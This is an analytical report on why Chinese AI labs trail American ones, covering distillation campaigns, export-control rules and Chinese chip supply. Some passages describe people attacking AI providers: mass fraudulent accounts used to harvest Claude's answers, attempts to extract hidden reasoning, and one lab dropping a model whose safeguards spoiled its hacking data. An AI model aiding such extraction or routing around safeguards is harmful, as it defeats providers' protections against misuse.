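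Ideas flow to the rich labs too. OpenAI and Google can read DeepSeek's papers and examine its open models, and researchers move in both directions. One economic study that Epoch AI cites found that when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2% to 3%. Market value isn't capability, but that figure gives no reason to think the effect is big enough to offset a tenfold gap.

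### Training on a stronger model's answers

In its original sense, distillation trains a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next fragment of text. Anyone can do this with an open-weight teacher. Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text and have to train on that. The industry now calls this distillation too.

Distillation appeals to labs short of chips because they pay for a hard answer once and can reuse it indefinitely, as a former Alibaba engineer explained in Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers dependent on other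 people's breakthroughs.

The clearest numbers come from DeepSeek, which used R1 as a teacher for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. The sizes in the table count only the parameters a model uses for each fragment of text, because R1 uses a small share of its parameters at a time.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
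| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student keeps most of the ability of its teacher, R1, on all three tests. The smallest keeps it only on MATH, where even a weak model now does well. It scores 33.8% on GPQA, but each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. R1 scores 46.5 points above guessing and the smallest student 8.8, so by that measure the student keeps about a fifth of R1's ability.

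The teaching material was about 800,000 examples of some 5,000 tokens (text fragments) each, or 4 billion tokens in total. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, training a 32-billion-parameter model on one pass through this text takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, which is a five-thousandth of what R1 took.

How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. Epoch AI compared distilled models with the pretraining compute that models normally need to reach the same scores, and found that distillation reduced compute several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. The savings probably differ because MATH mostly requires careful step-by-step work, which a distilled model can learn from examples, while GPQA also requires knowledge that has to fit inside the model.

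The evidence on distilling a broad range of abilities is thinner. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Other parts of its recipe also helped, so distillation cut the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the large ones they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. These votes understate the gap on hard tests, where small models fall much further behind, as GPT-5.4 mini did on hacking.

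Epoch AI guesses that distillation gives a several-fold gain across broad abilities, which is too little to cover a tenfold gap. It doubts that a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of skills. It also notes that distillation can't fully explain reasoning ability, because a model that has to work in many different environments usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning. A follower has to build and pay for that itself.

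### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax obtained perhaps 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what DeepSeek needed to train its Qwen student models.

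Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese labs since then and gives totals for five. The totals cover different periods, so the last column shows daily averages.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
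| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These counts depend on which accounts Anthropic traces to which company. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Heavier summer traffic explains part of the jump to 151 million. But even a full July at the reported peak of nearly 3 million a day would add only about 90 million, so Anthropic probably also traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

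Not every exchange is a training example. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own, and saved some for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. The totals show how much access the labs had, but they are weak evidence of how much their models improved.

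The most specific charge came from White House technology official Michael Kratsios, who wrote on 22 July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, as Reuters reported in *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). He published no evidence with the claim. By scaling01's dates, Fable 5 launched only 37 days before K3, which is enough time to collect answers and use them in post-training, but far too little to pretrain a model of K3's size on them. In its September account, Anthropic described Moonshot's relayed requests as going overwhelmingly to the older Opus models, and Z.ai as the lab going after Fable.

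Moonshot denied that K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. Five days after Kratsios's post, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and said that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It argued that Chinese releases follow American ones too closely for copying to explain them. A short interval does make wholesale copying unlikely, but a lab can quickly add material from a new model late in development. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

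Alibaba had not responded to Anthropic's distillation claims when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is standard practice. Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime in its report as a buyer of other people's conversations with Claude.

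OpenAI made its own, more cautious accusation on 30 September. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that over 4,000 users sent about 16,000 requests that tried to extract hidden reasoning, mostly on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the effort but wasn't sure that a single group ran all of it, and said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded.

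### How much copying explains

American officials attribute China's progress mainly to distillation. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

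There is good evidence that Chinese labs collected outputs from American models on a large scale. Two rival American companies have reported it, and Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found the practice described openly. The evidence about the effect of this practice is much weaker. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the labs harvested, but gives no figures. It also has an interest in the answer, since it supports export controls and argues that people wrongly read Chinese progress as a sign that the controls have failed.

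scaling01 tried to find the effect in the scores. Since some point between August and October 2025, Chinese labs have gained faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute and weaker models to help them. Distillation would explain this, but so would several other things. It's easier to improve when someone else has shown the direction, the index consists largely of tests that labs can practise for, and scaling01 was looking at the two fastest-rising Chinese companies.

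Hacking offers a slightly better test of whether distillation transfers mainly the skills it targets, because one lab targeted that skill. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai's researchers wrote hacking challenges and used the top model of another American lab, which Anthropic doesn't name, to solve them. They had tried Fable first but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 then more than doubled its predecessor's score on attacking the Chrome browser. Kimi K3, which came out a few weeks earlier and for which nobody has reported a similar campaign, did worst at hacking. These results fit the view that distillation transfers mainly the targeted skills. Anthropic disputes that view and says a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from exchanges that hardly touch those subjects. Z.ai also changed other things between its two models,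 so comparing them can't settle the question.

### Shutting off access

Both American companies tightened their defences during the year. Anthropic's systems look for coordinated accounts, block requests that resemble extraction, and can demand proof of identity. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful as training material than the original. OpenAI fixed a flaw that let one user recover another's hidden reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware, and added checks on text that might expose it. Independent researchers had recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July. After the three companies acknowledged the researchers' report, the same attacks no longer worked.

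Closing one route doesn't end a follower's access. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. Z.ai's switch away from Fable is more discouraging for defenders, because it suggests that a follower can go to whichever strong model has the weakest protection. A follower may not even need a closed teacher. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to replace Claude or GPT as teachers. But those models are months behind the frontier, so distilling from them can help a follower catch up with other followers but not with the leader.

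In a twelve-month forecast, the timing of an effect matters as much as its size. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation will probably hurt some Chinese labs sooner than limits on computing power, because distilled data goes into post-training, which produces the smaller releases between flagship models. Chan expects a compute shortage to show up mainly in large pretraining runs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a stronger prediction that Kratsios made in April, that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves.

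### What widens a lead

A leader can also withhold the models that followers would copy. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which the public can use. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. If so, a lab that trains on Fable 5's outputs is learning from a model that was already distilled from a larger one. A leader that withholds a model loses sales and users, so labs have a reason not to do it for long, but each month they wait also delays by a month when followers can start copying the model.

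Compute for experiments gives a slower but steadier advantage. A lab with a tenth of the chips can run roughly a tenth as many large experiments, and the shortfall accumulates because each result helps researchers choose the next experiment. In April, Epoch AI guessed that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese labs hadn't changed much, which would explain why the capability gap hadn't either. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years because of export controls and the difficulty of quickly expanding China's chip production, and that the American data-centre boom might widen the compute gap. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

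The newest source of advantage is AI that does AI research. In April, Epoch AI called the gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected that to change within a few years. It may be changing already. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks given to them in October, twice the share in March, and METR attributes most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's scores to AI's help with research. Even if every task were of that length and the agents' successes took no time, people would still have to do the remaining 54%, so research would go at most 1 ÷ 0.54, or 1.85 times, as fast. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and many experiments have to wait for chips regardless of who designs them.

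Followers get some of the same help. Alibaba used Claude to build practice environments for reinforcement learning and to work on model design, according to Anthropic, and SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. But a follower can't get the leader's unreleased model, or enough chips to run as many agents. A lab's advantage from automated research therefore grows the longer it keeps its best model to itself and the larger its existing lead in compute.

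### From a compute gap to a lag

A simple formula expresses the effect of these forces in months. Effective compute is the number of operations a lab has available, multiplied by the efficiency gain from its methods.

1. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *g* every year.
2. The follower has 1/*R* of the leader's compute, and copying multiplies what it gets out of it by *c*. Its effective compute is therefore *c*/*R* of the leader's.
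3. The leader was at that level *t* years ago, where *g*^*t* = *R*/*c*.
4. Taking logarithms gives the lag:

lag in years = ln(*R* ÷ *c*) ÷ ln(*g*)

If the gap is tenfold, copying gives a threefold gain and growth is tenfold a year, the lag is ln(10/3) ÷ ln(10) = 0.52 years, or about six months. Without copying, the lag is twelve months.

Measured growth in hardware is slower than the tenfold growth assumed for convenience. Epoch AI estimates that the chips added each quarter grow 2.5-fold a year, the largest data centre 3.3-fold, and the capacity to run agents 4.6-fold.

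| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag with a threefold gain from copying | Lag without copying |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 16 months | 30 months |
| 3.3-fold | 12 months | 23 months |
| 4.6-fold | 9 to 10 months | 18 months |
| 8-fold | 7 months | 13 months |
| 10-fold | 6 months | 12 months |

The hardware rates leave out better algorithms and data, so the lags in the top three rows are too long. The seven-month lag that Epoch AI measured on its index implies growth of about eightfold a year. With chips growing 2.5-fold, better algorithms and data would have to supply the remaining factor of 3.2. Because that factor is calculated from the measured lag, the lag can't also be used to test the formula.

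With eightfold annual growth, each factor of two changes the lag by four months. If better defences halve the gain from copying, the lag rises from seven months to eleven. If the gain is between twofold and fivefold, the lag is between nine months and four, about the same range as the published estimates for broad ability. The compute gap matters just as much. A developer with a fifth of the leader's compute would be three months behind, and one with a twentieth would be eleven months behind. Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold gap comes from two of the smaller Chinese companies.

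The formula breaks down for narrow skills. Distillation saved several orders of magnitude of compute on MATH, and a hundredfold gain set against a tenfold gap gives a lag of minus 13 months, which would put the follower over a year ahead. Distillation requires the leader's model to exist first, so the lag can't be shorter than the time it takes to get access to that model, collect its answers and train on them. This may be a few weeks for a skill that post-training can add, but for one that needs a new pretraining run it is three months or more, plus however long the leader held the model back.

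The formula also assumes that both sides grow at the same rate. If the leader's effective compute grows eightfold a year and the follower's only fourfold, perhaps because the leader has more AI help with its research, the two kinds of lag differ. For the backward-looking lag, we still divide by ln(8), so it stays at seven months. The forward-looking lag depends on the follower's growth, so we divide by ln(4) and get a little over ten months. Kimi K3's position in July looked similar, with a backward-looking lag of about five months and a forward-looking lag of nearly nine.

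After a year of such unequal growth, the gap left after copying has doubled from 3.3-fold to 6.7-fold. The backward-looking lag is then eleven months and the forward-looking lag is sixteen. The follower takes until mid-November of the first year to match a milestone the leader reached at the start of that year, and until May of the third year to match one the leader reached at the start of the second.

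## What export controls have done to chip supply and model releases

Export controls affect one term of that calculation, the follower's compute. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but nobody can say with confidence how far this has held Chinese models back. There is no comparable group of Chinese labs that could buy chips freely. Comparing the Chinese lag before and after the controls does not work either, because they began weeks before ChatGPT came out and Epoch AI's measurements of the lag only start in 2023. Comparing restricted developers with unrestricted ones helps a little. xAI and Meta can buy any chip they can afford and still trail OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on hard tests, so part of a Chinese lab's lag would probably exist without any controls.

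The US government has also changed the rules almost every year, sometimes loosening them. Chinese companies have stocked up before some changes and found ways around others. Any estimate of the controls' effect has to start with what they restricted at each date.

### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the chip rules, describes the controls of 7 October 2022 as limiting China's ability to buy and make advanced computing chips. Controls on chipmaking equipment date back to 2019, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Since 2022, Nvidia has needed a licence to ship China its H100, the chip that analysts now use as a standard unit of AI compute.

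Chinese companies had been ordering chips through affiliates abroad, so on 17 October 2023 BIS extended the controls to chips going to any country if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. The rule didn't say whether renting out a chip's computing power counted as supplying the chip. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result, demand for the chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. A December 2024 rule in the Federal Register added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. A shortage of that memory is now the main limit on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

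The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. It sorted the world into three groups, as Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains. Eighteen allies could import without limit, while China and the other arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. Every other country got a quota, by default 790 million total processing performance (TPP), or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's power, calculated by multiplying its peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation.

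The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it kept the existing controls on China. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating US rules, and that supplying data centres to train models for Chinese firms was a red flag for possible military use. Chinese firms continued to rent data-centre capacity.

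In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales to China of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, in return for a 25% fee to the US government. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports, citing congressional records, that between December and May Commerce approved 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips out of 3.4 million that suppliers had asked to ship.

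### The remote-access rule

BIS finally tightened its controls on rented chips in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) links the change to a scandal at Nvidia. The New York Times had reported that US intelligence officials regarded a former executive of Megaspeed as a Chinese asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, had already been accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China.

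That origin makes the rule a slightly better experiment than its predecessors, because a scandal at an American company, rather than a strong Chinese model, seems to have determined its timing. Chinese labs still had ten months to prepare, because the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill to close the same gap.

BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November. According to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies based in China or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The threshold applies to linked data centres as well as single ones, and the rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese. If a data centre won't identify its customers, the supplier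 is presumed to know that it provides such access.

Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s, or five racks of Nvidia's newer B200s. A rough calculation shows what a developer could train just below that limit:

1. Training mostly uses 16-bit operations, so 12 million TPP ÷ 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17.
2. If the run achieves a third of that peak, it gets 2.5 × 10^17 operations a second.
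3. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that adds up to about 2 × 10^24 operations.

Epoch AI estimated DeepSeek R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 operations, and the largest training runs passed 10^26 in 2025. The rule therefore lets a Chinese lab run experiments and some post-training at each unlinked site without a licence, but a frontier pretraining run would need one.

Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, unless the recipient is American and the supplier files monthly reports. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. VOA reports that BIS, in guidance of 1 December, set a deadline of 17 February 2027 for some of them. BIS will decide case by case, and nobody outside the government yet knows how many licences it plans to grant.

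The rule's wording doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip that stays there was never exported. According to industry insiders in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, Chinese companies are already exploring ways to rent data-centre capacity in the US and Europe through local entities without obvious ties to China. Of these rentals, only those in the US would fall outside the rule's wording.

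The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules. BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it the authority it now says it has. That bill has not become law. BIS also argues that its 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company used more than half of a foreign data centre's compute. It has invited companies in violation to report themselves.

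Congress may remove the doubt. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and has provisions against remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
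- The Match Act would restrict the chipmaking tools that companies such as ASML of the Netherlands can sell to China, after a period of negotiation with allies.

In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. He said this before news that the last lawmaker whose consent the leaders needed had agreed. Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, so 65% now looks low. None of the three measures would have much effect on models due in the first half of 2027. The ban on Blackwell sales would mostly put current practice into law, and controls on tools take years to affect the supply of chips.

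### Where Chinese compute comes from

Chinese developers get compute from domestic chips, licensed imports, smuggled hardware and rented capacity abroad. Analysts have decent estimates for the first two.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia sells 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output is worth 880,000 H100s against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4%. The details of the estimate look worse for 2027 than the total does:

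| Huawei chips, 2026 | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower domestic memory; Huawei designed the chip for processing users' prompts |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung stock from 2024 and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Only about a sixth of these chips both use high-bandwidth memory and come from a supply that China controls. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign memory this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling in ten times the domestic memory supply in 2028 would raise it to about 11%.

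Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows the same gap at a single site. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and should reach 141,000 in early 2028. Its current capacity is about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest American site. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, Horinger's 141,000 will be about 3% of it in early 2028.

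Even so, with 81,000 H100s' worth of compute, one developer using the whole site could train a model with 10^26 operations in about six weeks, again assuming a third of peak speed. In practice it would take longer, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and wastes more of each chip's capacity. Horinger could still produce a model on the scale of the 2025 frontier, so a shortage of hardware doesn't rule out domestic training. But a Chinese lab couldn't match the largest American training runs there, or run as many experiments during a training run.

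Licensed imports could have doubled the domestic supply. The 879,000 approved chips are equivalent to at least 880,000 H100s, as much as Huawei's 2026 output. The Council on Foreign Relations warned in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. But by May, about ten companies had permission to buy H200s and none had received one. In July a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few. Mathur, in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, found the orders marked "not shipped" in the congressional records. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China. Forecasters who treated the December 2025 approval as a jump in Chinese compute would have been wrong throughout 2026.

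The size of the smuggled supply is much less certain. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. At roughly $40,000 for a top Nvidia chip, those servers would hold at most 60,000 chips, since they contain other expensive parts. Insiders told the Journal that China has built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, but that these fall far short of what its labs need for training.

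Rented capacity is the hardest to measure and probably matters most for the best models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China, but a Malaysian data centre full of Chinese customers counts as Malaysian when capacity is sorted by location. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate. Reports about particular companies are more informative. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia.

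This supply has already begun to shrink. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Bankers are reconsidering loans for a Singapore cloud company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance, and Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. All three accounts come from unnamed sources, but they fit the incentives the rule creates.

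### What has happened to the models

The most detailed account of delays is a Reuters story of 26 November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That story and the Journal's article both mix public facts, claims from unnamed insiders and guesses about next year, so the table lists the three separately.

| Developer | Public fact | Unnamed sources | Expectation |
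|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Released GLM-5.4 in late November, built on an existing model | Had planned GLM-5.5 for November; better defences against distillation held it up | GLM-5.5 in early 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | Released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026 | Rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers | A year or more between major releases if all overseas access ends; K4 around mid-2027 |
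| DeepSeek | Has limited its chatbot since mid-November | Is training V5 on Huawei chips and moving compute from users to training | A successful V5 would show that Chinese chips can train frontier models |
| Alibaba | Chief executive says its next Qwen models are training on in-house chips | Has trained flagship models in Southeast Asia | More reliance on domestic chips |

The dates don't support headlines that blamed US chip rules for the delay to GLM-5.5. Z.ai had planned to release the model in November, and the rule took effect on the 19th of that month. A model of roughly three trillion parameters would have been deep into training by then. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, and said only that the chip rule could delay the launch further. A delay of a few weeks is also ordinary for any lab.

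According to one insider, Moonshot expects a year or more between major releases if it loses all its overseas computing, which hasn't happened yet. The rule still allows rentals below the threshold, BIS may grant some licences, and Moonshot is trying to rent more in Europe. On its usual six-month rhythm, K4 would be due in January, so a mid-2027 release would be about half a year late.

Signs of a compute shortage appeared before November. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions shortly after releasing K3 in July, and apologised in October for limiting usage after the K3.1 Pro update. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Journal that research, and especially new model releases, had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of computing capacity. American labs also ration popular models, so suspending subscriptions is weak evidence on its own, but the engineers' accounts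 are direct evidence that the shortage affected research as well as customers.

DeepSeek's V5 is the release to watch most closely. The company's last reported attempt to train on domestic hardware went badly. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei chips had delayed training of what was then DeepSeek's next model. If V5 is trained mainly on Ascend chips, comes out on time and performs well, that would greatly weaken the case that Chinese labs depend on rented Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that it plans to train V5 this way, and a model trained mainly on Ascend chips could still use a good deal of Nvidia hardware.

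### Why the effects come late

A new rule does not affect chips a company already owns, and some labs can legally keep using rented chips for nearly three months after the remote-access rule took effect. If a lab loses its overseas cluster on 17 February but finished pretraining a model in January, it can still do the post-training on a smaller cluster and release the model in spring. If it had planned to start pretraining a model in March, with three months of training and two of tuning, that model would have come out in August, so a forecaster tracking releases would see nothing unusual until then.

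A lab that loses access to chips during or just before a training run is affected sooner, so Moonshot's K4 may be the first visible case.

Loosening export controls also takes time to affect supply. Seven months after Trump announced the H200 approvals, they had led to very few shipments. A forecast for the next twelve months should therefore put more weight on the chips Chinese labs are using now than on what Washington decides next spring.

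The crackdown on distillation works faster, because copied answers mostly feed post-training, and it started earlier. One of Reuters' sources said Moonshot had already begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy. If those substitutes are good enough, the crackdown's effect could fade during 2027, just as the compute effect begins.

Two restrictions hit the same companies within months of each other. If a Chinese lab releases a disappointing update in January, the cause is probably distillation defences, bad luck or the older shortage. The remote-access rule is a plausible cause only of disappointing flagship models later in the year.

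### Three readings of the record

The fullest case that the controls work and should be tightened is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues that Chinese labs have kept close only because they smuggle chips, rent them abroad and distil American models. It says American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if Washington closes those routes, and that China could be level with the United States if it doesn't. Its evidence includes statements by Chinese executives who name compute as their main constraint. One, at a large cloud company, called the effect of supplying US chips to China "huge, really huge". Anthropic competes with the labs it wants Washington to restrict, but the executives' statements don't depend on its motives.

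The lag formula gives a rough estimate of the compute advantage that lead would require. With effective compute growing eightfold a year, a seven-month lag means the leader has about 3.4 times the follower's effective compute, a 12-month lag means 8 times, and a 24-month lag means 64 times. To lengthen the lag from seven months to 12, closing the routes would have to cut the Chinese labs' effective compute, relative to the leaders', to about two fifths of what it would otherwise be. A 24-month lag would require a cut to about a twentieth. The smaller cut looks possible for a lab that trains mainly on rented chips and distilled data, but the larger one is hard to believe unless American labs also pull ahead through automated research.

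CNAS forecast in July 2025 that the capability gap should widen as the controls took hold. More than a year later, the lag is still about six or seven months on broad measures, though the same lag now covers more capability. Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese labs evade them through smuggling and overseas rental. There is good evidence for that, and CNAS named smuggling as a weak point. But evasion could explain almost any result as long as some route stays open. If BIS enforces the November rule strictly and grants few licences, 2027 will be a fairer test of whether the controls widen the gap.

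Some argue that the controls speed up China's development of its own chips and of efficient methods. Jensen Huang and other critics argue that China should stay dependent on American technology. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, calling the restrictions a "huge boost" to domestic replacement, although he also describes a "total lockdown" in the short term. Efficiency gains are also consistent with this view. Z.ai says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times its size. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the scarcity of chips to Chinese developers' compute-efficient open models.

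Restrictions certainly raise demand for Chinese chips, but it is doubtful that they raise supply, because Huawei could already sell more than it makes. Its output is limited by memory and chipmaking tools, and the controls restrict both. Anthropic points out that Beijing was spending heavily on a domestic chip industry years before the controls, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks that losing American compute could bring China's chips forward but says "It is going to take a while." People who think the controls speed up China's chip industry and people who don't would mostly agree about the next twelve months. More Chinese models will train on Chinese chips in 2027, and most of those chips will still be worse than American ones. The two sides disagree mainly about 2030 and after.

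The third position is that Chinese labs developed capable models despite the controls. CNAS itself notes that DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched the performance of OpenAI's o1 a little more than four months after o1's release. Kimi K3 then came within months of the frontier. K3 is poor evidence for this position, though, if overseas Nvidia chips were decisive for it, because that would show a gap in the controls that could be closed.

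Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a domestic cluster of 50,000 accelerators. China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half* argues that the export controls were meant to prevent frontier-scale pretraining, and that a company with thin margins has now done it without imports. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* says Meituan's account still needs checking. Even if the account is accurate, a trillion-parameter model can be well behind the frontier, because parameter count measures only a model's size.

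Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* takes a middle position that fits these cases. It argues that Chinese developers can train on domestic chips at a higher cost, but will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years because the software for domestic chips is buggy and poorly documented. Higher costs lead to smaller models, fewer experiments and later releases, but wouldn't stop a determined lab from producing a good model.

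| Position | Prediction for 2027 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The controls work if Washington closes the gaps | Moonshot's K4 slips to mid-year or later, and the broad lag rises well above seven months by December | The lag stays near seven months although BIS has refused most licences |
| The controls speed up Chinese chips | V5 and the next Qwen perform well after training on domestic hardware, and Huawei's output keeps growing | Huawei's output stalls once its foreign memory runs out |
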